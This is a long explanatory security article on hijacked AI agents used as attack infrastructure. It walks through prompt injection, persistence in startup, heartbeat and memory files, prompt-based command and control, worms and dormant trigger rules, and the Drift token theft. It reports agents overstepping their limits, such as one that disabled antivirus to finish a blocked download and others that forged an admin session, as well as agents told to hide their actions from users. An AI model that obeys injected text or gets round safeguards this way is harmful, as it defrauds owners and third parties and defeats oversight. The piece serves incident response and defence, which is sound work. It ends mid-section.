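# Compromised AI Agents as Platforms for Further Attacks

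## What it means for an AI agent to become attack infrastructure

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages and call other services. The person or organisation that deploys an agent, its owner, usually gives it access to mailboxes, code, cloud accounts or internal documents, because it can do little useful work without such access. An attacker who takes over the agent can use that access against people the attacker has never had contact with. The agent then becomes part of the attack infrastructure, meaning the machines, accounts and channels an attacker works through to reach the final target.

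In a hypothetical case, a small manufacturer's sales office runs an agent on a shared mailbox. The agent summarises new messages, drafts replies and sends the routine ones. An attacker sends a message that looks like an ordinary enquiry but contains instructions for the agent to look up the company's regular correspondents and send one of them, a long-standing customer, a notice of changed bank details. The customer receives the notice from the company's real address, in a familiar tone, and pays the next invoice into the attacker's account.

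This case is invented, but researchers have carried out its main steps in the laboratory. The attack in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) used an email agent's search function to find the owner's frequent correspondents, then used its drafting and sending functions to send them phishing links or fraudulent financial requests. NIST, the US standards institute, has added automated phishing to AgentDojo, a public suite of tests for agent hijacking. It also found some DeepSeek models easier to trick into sending phishing emails than leading US models. Outside the laboratory, the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). These emails are evidence that criminals are trying the first step, but they do not show that an agent went on to defraud its owner's customer.

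### The parts of an agent, and how orders reach them

In the manufacturer's agent, the model reads the incoming message and produces the next action. The tools carry out that action by searching, drafting or sending mail. Credentials, such as the access token for the mailbox, let the tools act in the company's name. Memory holds notes the agent keeps between conversations, and startup files hold the standing instructions it loads at the start of every session.

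*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts fit together in OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances. The platform loads its plain-text startup files at the start of every session without checking whether anyone has altered them, and the model treats their contents as authoritative. By default, the platform also carries out any tool call the model produces, with no second authorisation. An attacker who can put suitable text in front of the model can therefore use the tools, and one who can get text into a startup file can use them again in the next session.

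The manufacturer's attacker got in by *indirect* prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent read and then followed as if they came from its owner. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model, which matters for agents that take requests from strangers, for instance in a public chat. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the weakness to the way language models work. A database can keep instructions and data apart, so that nothing a visitor types into a web form can run as a command, but a language model predicts what comes next in a single sequence of text, and current models enforce no security boundary inside that sequence.

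One injected email that triggers one fraudulent notice is a fairly simple attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term promptware for prompts that work like malware, with later stages that include persistence (keeping control after a session ends or a system restarts), spread to other systems, and command and control (C2). C2 is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to compromised systems and receives results. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a simple version of C2, which the company demonstrated against ChatGPT and OpenAI fixed in December 2025. A file that the user shared planted a rule in ChatGPT's memory that made it open a particular email from the attacker and follow the instructions in it before answering any message. The attacker could then change the orders by sending a new email. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques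 against and through AI systems, has an entry for agents that serve as C2.

### A test with two conditions

Attackers turn someone else's AI agent into attack infrastructure when they control or borrow it, or the model behind it, and use it for a further step against another system.

An attacker can borrow an agent's resources without ever obtaining a password or key. *Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent resource hijacking. The researchers built 300 attack scenarios in isolated, simulated environments, covering resources from graphics processors and cloud budgets to official accounts and company email, and recorded what the agents did with them. The attacks succeeded in 70.0% to 89.6% of cases on average, depending on the model. When the researchers tried to make the agents hand over the resources directly, the success rate fell by 62.4 to 84.0 percentage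 points. An agent that will not disclose a key will often still use it on a stranger's behalf. These are benchmark results, and the researchers' further trials in live group chats and on a social network for agents involved only agents they had deployed themselves. Still, the results show why an owner who finds no evidence of stolen credentials cannot conclude that no attacker has used them.

"Another system" means a system or person beyond the agent and the data it normally handles. That system may belong to the agent's owner. For example, an attacker who moves from a company's agent to the company's payroll server has used the agent as infrastructure. The situation is harder when the target is a downstream victim, an outsider who has no say over the agent and cannot see its logs.

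An attack that only steals from the agent's owner does not meet the test. Researchers found a flaw in Superhuman, an email application with an AI assistant, that let one malicious message make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's online form. Willison notes in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that these included financial, legal and medical information, and that the company issued a fix. The harm may be serious, but it is limited to the mailbox's owner unless the attacker uses the stolen material against someone else. In one of Radware's demonstrations, ChatGPT collected addresses from the user's inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which then sent the same malicious email to each address. This case meets the test because the agent did the reconnaissance for the next attack. It is a weak instance, however, because the new emails came from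 the attacker's server and did not carry the trust that a message from the user's own account would have.

An agent that the attacker built and pays for also falls outside this category, however much damage it does. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator combined it with another model to compromise several Mexican government bodies. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) adds JadePuffer, described as the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model. In these reports, the attackers reached real victims without needing to hijack another organisation's agent. An account that the attacker opened gives investigators at least a lead to the attacker, whereas tracing a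 hijacked agent leads them to an innocent owner. The classification changes if the attacker's own agent runs on somebody else's model server or account, a practice known as LLMjacking, because the owner of that server or account is then involved in the attack without knowing it.

An agent can also attack without an attacker behind it. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a March 2026 study by a firm that evaluates the cyber capabilities of AI models, separates two risks. An *agentic attack vector* is an agent that an attacker exploits as a pivot point for an operation. An *agentic threat actor* is an agent that takes offensive action against its owner without direction from an attacker or a designer. The firm studied the second risk in a simulated company network. In one scenario, a lead agent pressed a second agent to retrieve a restricted document from the company wiki. The second agent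 found a secret key in the wiki's source code, forged an administrator's session and fetched the document. These agents don't count as attack infrastructure, because no attacker had injected instructions or was otherwise using them. The same is true of a real intrusion that OpenAI reported in 2026, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation.

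Irregular's other scenarios are harder to classify. In one, a malicious user asked a backup agent to download a file that was actually malware, and the antivirus software blocked the download. In one run, the agent then found an administrator's password in a script, switched off the antivirus and finished the job. Irregular treats this as threat-actor behaviour because nobody told the agent to touch the antivirus. It also counts as attack infrastructure under the two conditions, because an outsider set the task and used the agent to place malware on a server. Irregular's classification depends on who chose the harmful method. An incident responder more urgently needs to know whether there is an attacker to find and shut out, as there is in this scenario.

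### Four uses

Attackers can use an agent, or the model behind it, in four broad ways. These differ in who is harmed and in whether the owner will find anything wrong with the agent itself.

| Use | What the attacker does | Who suffers harm | Has the attacker compromised the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the agent's access | Has the agent send messages, change files or call services under its owner's accounts | The downstream victim, and the owner in whose name the agent acts | Yes, if only for one session |
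| Using its computing power | Runs workloads on the agent's machines, or sends prompts to its model | The owner, who pays; also a downstream victim if the work supports another attack | Not necessarily: an exposed model server will answer an attacker with no agent involved |
| Relaying traffic | Passes orders or stolen data through an AI service or an agent's connections, so that they resemble ordinary use | The organisation whose infected machines exchange the traffic, and the owner or provider whose service carries it | Often not: the service may work as designed while the compromise lies elsewhere |
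| Infecting other agents | Has the agent pass the attacker's instructions to agents that it meets | The owners of those agents, and then their contacts | Yes, and a worm is built to keep it so |

The manufacturer's case belongs in the first row. Misuse of computing power needs more care, because much of it is plain theft of service. Zeng and colleagues give the example of an outsider who induces a project's agent to train a personal model on the organisation's graphics processor. The organisation loses money and capacity, but there is no further target, so the case does not meet the test. It would meet the test if the processor were used to crack passwords stolen from another company.

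These uses can be combined, because infecting other agents gives an attacker more agents for the other uses. *AgentWorm* describes a worm tested against unmodified OpenClaw on an isolated network. The worm writes itself into an agent's startup file, runs at each new session and spreads to other agents in shared channels. Zhang and colleagues note that each infected agent also serves as a platform for other aims, and they tested payloads that surveyed the host machine, used up its resources or fetched new instructions from a web address.

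### The botnet

A botnet is a network of compromised machines that an operator controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen et al., 2026) names two established uses for botnets: mining cryptocurrency, as Smominru and WannaMine did, and flooding a victim with traffic until its service fails, as Mirai did. Both uses depend on having many machines, and any single machine hardly matters.

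The researchers' own experiments tested how an attacker might recruit agents in those numbers. Language models often get the full name of a new software project or add-on wrong, and they tend to make the same mistakes, so an attacker can register a wrong name in advance and wait for agents to fetch the attacker's version, which contains instructions to run a script. In laboratory tests of 10 or 20 attempts per configuration, the full attack worked in 20% to 65% of attempts against coding assistants and 40% to 100% against general assistants such as OpenClaw. The samples are small and the researchers did not build a botnet, but the results are enough to treat recruiting agents as a practical possibility.

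In this kind of attack, the agent is only the entry point. Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs* describes a conference talk that included a demonstration on Claude Computer Use, an agent that operates a desktop. The agent visited a web page, downloaded a program labelled as a support tool and ran it, which connected the machine to the speaker's command-and-control (C2) server. The speaker then controlled the machine through conventional malware, without needing the agent. Because the machine is now an ordinary bot, an ordinary search for malware has a fair chance of finding the infection.

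The comparison fits less well when the agent itself receives the attacker's instructions. The variant of AgentWorm that fetches instructions from a web address needs no malicious program on the machine, only some lines of text in a startup file. Such an agent is also less dependable than a bot because, as Brodt and colleagues point out, an injected prompt can have different results each time, whereas a shell command does the same thing. Even so, a single hijacked agent may be valuable to an attacker. Ten thousand hijacked cameras can overwhelm a website, but an agent with access to a company's mailbox can email customers as the company, which the cameras can't do.

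### The confused deputy

The closest older idea to the mailbox case concerns misplaced authority. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep a file of usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler write to it because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

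The user never had the right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on the user's behalf. Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It held authority from both the company and the user, and could not state which it was using for a given request. His remedy was the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have had to pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have passed one for the billing file.

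The manufacturer's agent is a deputy in the same position. It is authorized to send mail and the attacker is not, so the attacker uses it to send the customer a notice under the company's authority. The mail system has no basis for rejecting the notice. Zeng and colleagues describe the same problem for detection, since the individual operations in such an attack are often legitimate even though they now serve the attacker's goal.

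Hardy's compiler misused its authority, but it did not treat the file name as instructions, and it kept compiling as its programmers intended. An AI agent can take its whole task from the text it was supposed to process, so the attacker can choose the action as well as its target. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that a classical confused deputy can be repaired, but that the owner of a language model can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. Capabilities still limit the damage, because an agent cannot use authority it does not hold. They do not help when the task itself requires broad authority. For example, an agent that answers a company's mail must be able to write to the company's customers.

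An agent with memory or startup files may also store the attacker's instructions and act on them again in later sessions until someone finds and removes the altered text, whereas the compiler did its damage in a single run.

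## How attackers take over an agent and keep control of it

To control someone else's agent beyond a single action, an attacker has to get instructions into the model's input, make them persist after the session ends, and find a way to send new ones. An incident responder usually traces these stages in reverse, from a strange message or unexplained connection back to the email, add-on or open port that let the attacker in.

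Brodt and colleagues set out the process as a kill chain, a security term for the sequence of steps in an attack. Theirs has seven stages:

1. *Initial access* is the prompt injection itself. It is complete once the attacker's text is in the model's context, the text the model is working from at that moment.
2. *Privilege escalation* is jailbreaking, which means getting the model to do something that its training or its owner's instructions tell it to refuse.
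3. *Reconnaissance* is a search for files, tools and other agents within reach. In a conventional intrusion the attacker does this before breaking in, but here the injected text has the model do it afterwards.
4. *Persistence* keeps the instructions in place after the session.
5. *Command and control* (C2) lets the attacker change them.
6. *Lateral movement* carries the attack to other agents, users or systems.
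7. *Actions on objective* are the harm the attacker wanted, such as theft, fraud or running malicious code.

Attackers can skip or merge stages, but command and control (C2) works only if the instructions already persist and the application fetches text from the internet.

The researchers sorted thirty-six cases from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages each one reached, but they give different totals for cases with four or more stages. The total is at least twenty-one in the abstract and at least fifteen in the introduction. Their summary by period adds up to twenty-two (none in 2023, seven in 2024 and fifteen since), as does a row-by-row count of the cases. Thirteen of the twenty-two reached four stages, and nine reached five, the most in any case.

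The scoring is also generous in places. For EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, and GeminiJack, an attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise, the only entry under privilege escalation is that the application automatically pulled in the attacker's text. Without that entry, each attack would have three stages. Most of the thirty-six cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the rise since 2023 reflects what researchers can do rather than how often criminals do it.

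### Four ways in

Much of the public evidence on how attackers get into agents comes from OpenClaw. On 9 February, MITRE (2026), which maintains ATLAS, published an investigation of the platform with four case studies, all of them researchers' findings or demonstrations. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explains that the team was looking for "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. The recurring techniques were prompt injection, misuse of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration.

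The most common route in the kill chain cases is **hostile content** that the agent reads during its work. In Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, a demonstration from March 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used such content to take over three related agents. Kimi Claw read a document he had asked it to analyse, NanoClaw visited a website, and OpenClaw received an email, which worked without any human action. The method has also appeared outside demonstrations. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the company Forever Security described an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that was designed to get OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package. This is evidence only of an attempted takeover.

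At this point only the model's context has changed, and the attack normally ends with the session unless the attacker's text reaches a file or memory that the agent will load again. The attack leaves traces in the hostile item, which the attacker may have taken down if it was a web page, and in the agent's record of prompts and tool calls, if the owner keeps one.

**An exposed control interface.** An attacker who can reach the page or port from which the owner runs the agent can give it instructions directly, without hiding them in a document. In MITRE's first case study, dated 25 January 2026, a security researcher found hundreds of real OpenClaw deployments with control interfaces open to the public internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected applications from the configuration file. The researcher could also gain full administrator rights inside the container, the closed-off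 environment in which the agent ran, by typing requests into the chat window that used the agent's skills.

The agent may be unchanged after such an intrusion, since the attacker uses it just as the owner does. An investigator would look for connections to the control port from unfamiliar addresses and for conversations that the owner did not start. The owner has to treat every credential in the configuration file as stolen.

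**Poisoned skills and extensions.** A skill is a package of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability. MITRE's second case study describes a demonstration in which researchers shared a poisoned skill on ClawdHub, a public registry for OpenClaw. A prompt hidden in the skill led the agent to run the researchers' code on the user's machine. The researchers also exploited flaws in the registry's programming interface to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but agents may not have run the skill after every download, so this figure does not measure how many machines were compromised.

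Criminals use this route too. Trellix's *When Agents Go Rogue* reports active exploitation of OpenClaw in January and February 2026, beginning with a large supply-chain campaign against the skill registry. The danger is greater on OpenClaw because, as MITRE notes, third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly to its memory. A malicious skill's instructions may therefore remain in memory after the skill is removed. An investigator can start with the package name, version and installation date.

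Malware already running under the user's account can take over an agent by editing the files that control its behavior. OpenClaw does not check these files for changes. MITRE's ATLAS entry *AI Agent* (AML.T0108) covers the use of agents for command and control (C2) and lists altered configuration as one way to keep control of them.

MITRE's third case study involves changing an agent's settings through the user's browser rather than with malware. A researcher found a flaw in OpenClaw (CVE-2026-25253) that let a web page, after one click on a crafted link, reach OpenClaw's gateway on the user's machine and rewrite the agent's configuration. An attacker could then turn off requests for user confirmation, break out of the sandbox and run commands directly on the host. There is little evidence of real attacks by this route. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*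 (Matsuoka, 2026) lists persistence in an agent's stored state among the mechanisms that have occurred in operational incidents, but MITRE classes changes to an agent's configuration as demonstrated only. The likely traces are a configuration file that changed when nobody was upgrading or administering the agent, and safety settings that nobody remembers turning off.

### The trojanised Claude Code extension

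The best-documented supply-chain case reached real users in October 2026. It concerns Cursor's AI code editor, which has its own extension marketplace, and Claude Code, one of the extensions available there.

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for Cursor. Fireworks exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it, and the attacker used the key to copy stored records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to enter some of Cursor's online business tools, and later used another stolen credential to reach the cache from which the marketplace served extensions. On 29 October the attacker placed modified copies of the Claude Code extension there. They stayed available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users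 received one.

According to Cursor's later account, Anthropic did not publish the copies, and the attacker did not exploit a flaw in Anthropic's product. The claim in some early headlines that the official extension had been compromised was therefore wrong. Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions, never held the malicious version, so a check of the original source would have found nothing wrong.

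According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the added code collected details of the machine and its user, put the attacker's key on the list of keys that permit remote login, and tried to open a tunnel to the attacker's server, with background scripts that retried about once a minute. The remote login failed on most machines because the code contained errors and lacked the administrator rights it needed. The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) adds that the code also reported the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like keys or passwords. Users with automatic updates on could receive the code without doing anything. Researchers had seen no further malicious software arrive by the time of that report.

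The extension was ordinary malware that arrived through an agent's supply chain, and no language model followed the attacker's instructions. It left ordinary traces: a login key labelled "svc-telemetry", new scheduled tasks and repeated connections to one server. Uninstalling the extension might not remove the scripts, which ran independently of it. Hall (2026) points out in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that an extension has the same permissions as the editor and the person using it. It could therefore have rewritten any agent instructions that person could edit, but Cursor's list of the extension's actions includes no such change.

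The attacker found the first credentials in old agent records. Logs that help an owner investigate a hijacked agent can also give an attacker a way in if they contain unredacted passwords and keys.

### Instructions that outlast the session

Matsuoka calls an injected instruction durable if it survives clearing the current context. Text in a startup file is durable because the agent reloads it as trusted instructions every session, and the model cannot reliably tell which lines the owner wrote.

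MITRE found that OpenClaw's memory stores text from web pages, user commands and output from third-party skills in the same way, without a trust level or expiry date. Weeks after reading a hostile page, the agent can therefore treat a sentence from it as if the user had said it.

Brodt and colleagues distinguish such memories from hostile text that stays in a mailbox or document store and takes effect only when a search retrieves it. Their table lists seventeen of the thirty-six cases as achieving some form of persistence. Nine of these depended on retrieval and six did not. Of the other two, one persisted in a code repository and one lasted only until the session ended.

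| Where the instructions are | When they reach the model | What an investigator may find |
|---|---|---|
| Startup or identity file | At the start of every session | Lines the owner did not write, or a change date that matches no upgrade |
| OpenClaw's heartbeat file | Every 30 minutes by default | Added lines, and outside requests at the same interval |
| Scheduled task | Whenever the task falls due | A task that the owner did not create |
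| Long-term memory | In every later conversation | An entry that matches nothing the user asked the agent to remember |
| Stored email, document or calendar entry | Only when a search or query retrieves it | The item itself, and a record that the agent read it shortly before acting |

For Agent Commander, Rehberger chose OpenClaw's heartbeat file, a list of things for the agent to check at regular intervals. The agent can complete these checks without notifying the user, and owners often assign them to a cheaper, weaker model, which is less likely to detect an attack. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the injected text created a scheduled task there instead.

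### Instructions that wait

An attacker can plant an instruction that takes effect only later. Matsuoka analyses this possibility under the name Order 66, after a fictional order that turns a trusted army against those it protects. One message *seeds* a conditional rule in the agent's memory or startup files and does nothing else. A later message, which may look routine and may come from someone else, meets the condition and *activates* the rule. Neither message looks as suspicious as a complete attack would, and an investigator who finds only the second has missed the cause. Replacing the model will not remove a rule held in memory, nor will clearing the memory remove one trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds.

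Matsuoka's main concern is a dormant rule that makes many agents destroy data at about the same time. He writes the conditions for this as

C = I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U

where ∧ means "and". A malicious rule must exist (I), survive until the attacker needs it (D) and meet its trigger (T). The agent must have the authority to act (A) on a target that matters (W), and containment and recovery must fail (U). The attack must also reach many agents. An attacker can build the rule into something they all install and then broadcast the trigger, or seed the rule after deployment and then broadcast the trigger, or have infected agents pass it to one another.

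Preventing any one of the six conditions stops the attack by every route. For example, an approval system outside the model can deny the agent the authority to delete anything, and protected offline backups can make recovery possible. If the owner cannot guarantee that at least one condition is prevented, blocking a single route is not enough, because scanning new skills does not catch a rule planted later, and blocking broadcast triggers does not stop agents from infecting one another.

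Matsuoka found no case of the complete chain in public evidence up to 5 August 2026, although each of its mechanisms has appeared in at least one experiment or incident. He warns against treating those separate results as one observed attack. The absence of a complete case is reassuring only about destruction on that scale, and someone may still have kept lasting control of a single agent.

### Remote control without malware

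An attacker can send new orders to a compromised agent without using malware. The agent needs only a standing instruction to check some outside text periodically and a tool that can fetch it. Whatever the attacker writes there becomes the agent's next task. The fetch may look like the agent's everyday browsing or mail checking.

Rehberger demonstrated both the conventional method and this newer one in October 2024. Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes the conventional one. As in the conference demonstration that Ethiack describes, a web page led Claude Computer Use to install a program presented as a support tool. This connected the machine to a server running Sliver, a C2 program that security testers use. The attack left the usual traces of an infection: a downloaded file, a changed file permission, a new process and a connection to an unfamiliar server.

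The other demonstration, also known as ZombAI, used ChatGPT and installed nothing. A web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep fetching orders from discussion threads on GitHub. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first C2 channel to work entirely through prompts. They find only one other among their thirty-six cases, a January 2026 attack called Reprompt, in which Microsoft Copilot kept fetching new prompts from the attacker's server during a single session.

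The count of two cases with C2 may be too low. In Radware's ZombieAgent demonstration, a planted memory made ChatGPT take orders from the attacker's emails, but Brodt and colleagues do not list C2 among its stages. If they did, ZombieAgent would be the only case in their table with six stages.

In MITRE's fourth case study, dated 3 February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used the method against OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands. They built a web page whose hidden text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses for control messages. The model then ran a script without asking the user. The script added instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the platform gives the model in later sessions, and the agent began to take commands from a remote server. The ATLAS entry AML.T0108 describes this use of an agent in general terms and notes that an attacker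 may also tell the agent not to report its actions to the user.

Rehberger built Agent Commander, a server for controlling many such agents. Each hijacked agent checks in regularly, collects a task written in ordinary language and works out how to do it. In one test, OpenClaw followed his instruction to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to the server. The operator only had to describe the result, whereas in the ZombAIs demonstration the operator had to know which commands to run on the victim's machine.

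An attacker may change only a few lines in the agent's heartbeat file, which a search for malicious programs would not find. The more useful traces are the altered file, the repeated requests to the same outside address and the text of the attacker's orders. That text will exist only if the owner records prompts, and Embrace The Red warns that it is extremely difficult to work out why an agent acted as it did without it. Rehberger also expects hijacked agents to check in less often in future and to leave information at agreed places for the attacker to collect, which would make regular timing a weaker clue. Some attackers already pass their orders through public AI assistants, which makes the destination of the requests a weaker clue as well.

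### Further use

Once an attacker can set an agent's tasks, the attacker can use the agent's existing tools and credentials without changing anything else about it. In Rehberger's demonstrations, agents listed the processes on a machine and took a screenshot of an inbox. He also suggests tasks that he did not report carrying out, such as watching other organisations' websites, posting on social media, clicking on advertisements to earn money, and finding new flaws while moving through a network.

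The evidence now spreads beyond the agent. The owner may find messages in a sent folder, changes in a code repository or entries in a cloud provider's logs, all under the agent's legitimate account. Downstream victims will have other parts of the record, which the owner cannot see. If the agent can run commands, the attacker may also use it to install conventional malware. Brodt and colleagues warn that this can start a second kill chain, unrelated to the first. An investigator may then remove either the malware or the agent's altered startup file and leave the other in place.

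### How far the malware analogy holds

The comparison with malware helps organise an investigation. An attacker still needs a way in, a way to keep access and a channel for sending commands, and defenders can look for signs of each. Familiar precautions, such as keeping an inventory of installed software and monitoring important files for changes, apply to agents with little adjustment.

The comparison is a less reliable guide to what will happen next, because a model may refuse or misread an order. In the ZombAIs demonstration, Rehberger's first attempts had Claude download the program from the command line, and the model objected that the address was untrusted. It complied when the page asked it to fetch the tool with the browser. With Agent Commander, some hijacked agents followed only part of the heartbeat instructions, and one eventually stopped following them. Another identified the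 planted lines as a backdoor while summarising its notes for the day.

These failures give defenders chances that ordinary malware does not, but they are a poor basis for security. Rehberger found that Claude Opus 4.6 was better at catching his attacks, but that with some testing he could still find reliable ways past it. An agent also may not be running on the model its owner expects. NanoClaw did not specify a model by default, and Rehberger found that it fell back on a much older one, which made the attack easy. Similarly, if an agent's heartbeat runs on a cheaper model, its owner learns little about the heartbeat's resistance to attack by testing the main model.

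The same flexibility can also help the attacker, because a hijacked agent may find a way around a problem the attacker did not foresee. In the ZombAIs demonstration, Claude could not at first find the program it had downloaded, so it searched the disk, found the file, made it executable, and ran it. Malware such as the trojanised Claude Code extension can do only what its programmer provided for, and on most machines the extension's remote login failed.

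This unpredictability can make an investigator's tests misleading. The same agent may refuse the instructions in a suspicious email on one run and follow them on the next, so a harmless result does not show that the email is safe. Nor does it show that the agent is uncompromised, because a planted rule may take effect only on a trigger that the test did not include. The contents of the agent's startup files, memory and scheduled tasks are better evidence than its behaviour on a single run.

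## Attacks on other organisations through an agent's accounts and connections

As in the mailbox case, the systems connected to an agent carry out its requests without checking whether the owner wanted them. They also carry out requests from an attacker who has only the agent's credentials.

| Connection | What an attacker can do with it | Why the other side accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated login token | Read or change data in a connected service, with or without the agent | The service checks the token, not who is holding it |
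| Shared workspace, such as a chat channel or support thread | Post links, instructions or stolen data where outsiders will read them | The post comes from a known member |
| Code repository | Copy private code and any secrets in it, or add code that other people will install | The account has permission to read and publish |
| Outgoing mail | Send fraudulent requests to the owner's contacts | The message comes from the owner's real address |
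| Another agent | Have it do something that the first agent has no tool for | The second agent expects its tasks to come from other agents |

### How a delegated token works

Many agents connect to other services through OAuth, a standard that lets one application act in another on a user's behalf. For example, the manufacturer's sales office might want its agent to look up orders in a customer database that another company hosts. An administrator signs in to the database once, without giving the agent the password, and passes any second security check. The administrator then approves a list of permissions for the agent, and the database issues an *access token*, a string of characters that the agent attaches to each request. The database usually also issues a *refresh token*, which lasts longer and lets the agent get a new access token when the old one expires.

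Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which give access to anyone who presents them. The database checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the requested action, but unless configured to do so, it does not check that the request came from the agent's own server. A thief who copies the token does not face the password or the second check, because the administrator has already passed both, and the database logs the thief's requests under the agent's account. Changing the administrator's password may not end the thief's access, so the owner has to revoke both the token and the refresh token that could replace it.

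When a supplier hosts the agent, it usually also stores the tokens for all its customers. A single break-in at the supplier can then give an attacker access to accounts at hundreds of organisations.

### Salesloft Drift

This happened in August 2025 to customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that the software company Salesloft sells to businesses for their websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records and support cases.

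The intrusion began months earlier. Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm Salesloft hired to investigate. Between March and June the attacker had access to the GitHub account where Salesloft kept its code, and used it to download material, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment. In its closing summary, Mandiant added that the attacker used GitHub access tokens to look for secrets, but did not explain how the attacker obtained those tokens.

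The thefts from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker, whom Google tracks as UNC6395, exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for AWS keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Google judged that the attacker's main aim was to collect credentials. On 9 August the attacker also used tokens from a related product, Drift Email, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

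Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed timeline of what the attacker did in its Salesforce account. On 12 August the attacker logged in with the Drift integration's credential and listed the types of data in the account. Over the next two days the attacker counted records, studied how support staff handled cases and looked up the limits on automated requests. On 17 August the attacker switched to a new internet address, copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job, but Cloudflare's investigators reconstructed the theft from other logs.

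The stolen text included anything customers had pasted into a support request, but not attachments. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that let software use its services) in the text and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

The attackers used the agent's credentials and did not need to steer its model. Neither Google nor the affected companies describe a prompt injection, and a model that refused every hostile instruction would not have prevented the theft. This makes the case a borderline example of using an agent as attack infrastructure, because the attackers used the agent's access but not the agent itself. Investigators would find the attackers' queries in the Salesforce logs, but no trace of the theft in Drift's conversations with website visitors. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of IP addresses,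 so a successful login with a Drift token from any other address was suspect.

Estimates of how many organisations the attackers reached differ widely because they measure different things. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 *potentially* affected organisations, which may include some that lost nothing. Cloudflare estimated "hundreds". By early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025), but this figure leaves out any that had not yet investigated or chose not to disclose it.

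On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August, six days after the attacker had finished there. Salesloft at first underestimated the breach and told customers without a Salesforce connection that they were not affected. On 28 August Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google also revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace. Elastic, a software company, investigated even though it had received no notice of any impact. It found one email account exposed through Drift Email, but the attacker had not reached Elastic's Salesforce data.

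Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. It replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. Customers who had connected Drift to other software with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves. Drift came back online on 16 September. By then Salesforce had reconnected Salesloft's main platform, but it kept Drift disabled until further notice, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

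Revoking the tokens stopped further theft but did not invalidate the credentials in the text already stolen. Cloudflare expected the attacker to use them against the customers of affected companies, and its timeline includes a possible early example. On 9 August, before the attacker had entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account, someone using the same internet address as the attacker tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare could not establish where it came from, but it may have been in another Drift customer's data. Such attacks could reach companies that had never dealt with Salesloft or heard of Drift.

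### The Nx packages

Later the same month, another attacker used AI agents that developers had installed on their machines. Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025 the attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the public registry for JavaScript code, where they stayed available for four hours.

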